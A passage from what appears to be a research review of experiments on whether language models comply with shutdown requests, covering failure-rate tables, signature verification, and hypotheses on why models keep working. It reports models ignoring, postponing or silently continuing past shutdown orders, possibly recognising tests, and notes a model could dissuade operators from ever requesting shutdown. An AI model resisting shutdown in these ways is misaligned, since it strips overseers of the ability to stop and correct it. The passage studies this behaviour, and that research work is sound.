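| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 |

When the models couldn't check a shutdown request's signature, Qwen and Fable 5 ignored many genuine requests and nearly all the fake ones, while Gemini obeyed most of both. Once Fable 5 could check the signature, the share of genuine requests it ignored fell from 23.0% to zero. A high rate of ignoring requests can therefore reflect caution about security rather than an attachment to running.

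In the version without the check, the model silently carried on with the task in 77% of the failures, rather than refusing or postponing. A developer who monitored only for explicit refusals would have missed most of them.

The models may have recognised that they were being tested. When other AI systems judged the transcripts, they put the chance that the benchmark ones came from an evaluation at 95% or more. They put it at 79% for the SWE-chat transcripts, close to the 81% for real use. Another limit is that the tests cover only requests that have already arrived. A model that talked its operator out of ever asking would score as fully compliant, even though Thornley's first theorem is about preventing requests.

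### Why do models keep working?

A model might keep working after being told to shut down because it expects to lose reward if it stops, because training has given it a habit of finishing tasks, because the instructions confuse it, or because it imitates people or fictional machines that resist.

Confusion explains much of the resistance Schlatter and colleagues found, since clearer instructions removed nearly all of it. Confusion also appears in *ShutdownMod*, where Kimi treated a token-budget warning to stop immediately as a reason to hurry: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". But confusion over authority can't explain every failure, since 60.8% of the failures on SWE-chat came after the model had verified the signature. Some of these may have been mistakes in using the controls, because in 18.5% of all SWE-chat failures the model agreed to stop but chose the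 postpone action.

Biyani and colleagues used another model to categorize the reasons that models gave for their failures. In 26% to 34% of failures, depending on the set of tasks, the stated reason was that the task came first or was nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious, at 39%. On SWE-bench, models gave no reason for about half the failures. A stated reason may not be the real cause, but the reasons about the task fit a habit of finishing. Training that rewards only completed tasks could produce such a habit even in a model that doesn't forecast reward.

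This habit is difficult to distinguish from an expected loss of reward. If reward comes only at the end of a task, a model near the end usually has more to lose, because its chance of success is higher. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of the recordings to 1.2% near the end, as both explanations predict. On Terminal-Bench, they peaked around the middle at 4.5% and fell to 1.9% by the end, which fits neither explanation well. This is partly because Qwen found the requests less suspicious later on.

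The DeepMind result is evidence against one version of the expected-loss explanation. A model that expected reward from its own future operation should resist more, not less, after learning that it will be wiped. The model could still expect reward from finishing the current task. Researchers could test this by telling it that another agent will finish the task. A model whose goal is to get the task done would then have little reason to resist, but one that expects reward only for finishing the task itself would still lose that reward if it were shut down.

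Imitation is the hardest explanation to test, because language models learn from both stories about machines that fight for survival and accounts of conscientious people who finish their work. If the stories mattered most, dramatic requests should provoke the most resistance. In the version of *ShutdownMod* without a signature check, the request most like a film script, an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, produced the fewest failures (0.9% on SWE-bench and 3.1% on Terminal-Bench). The warning about the token budget produced the most (20.6% and 31.1%). These results are evidence against imitation of rebellious machines, but a model that imitated a diligent programmer close to a deadline would behave much like one trained to finish tasks. Separating those two explanations would require comparing models trained on different text, which neither Schlatter's team nor Biyani's did.
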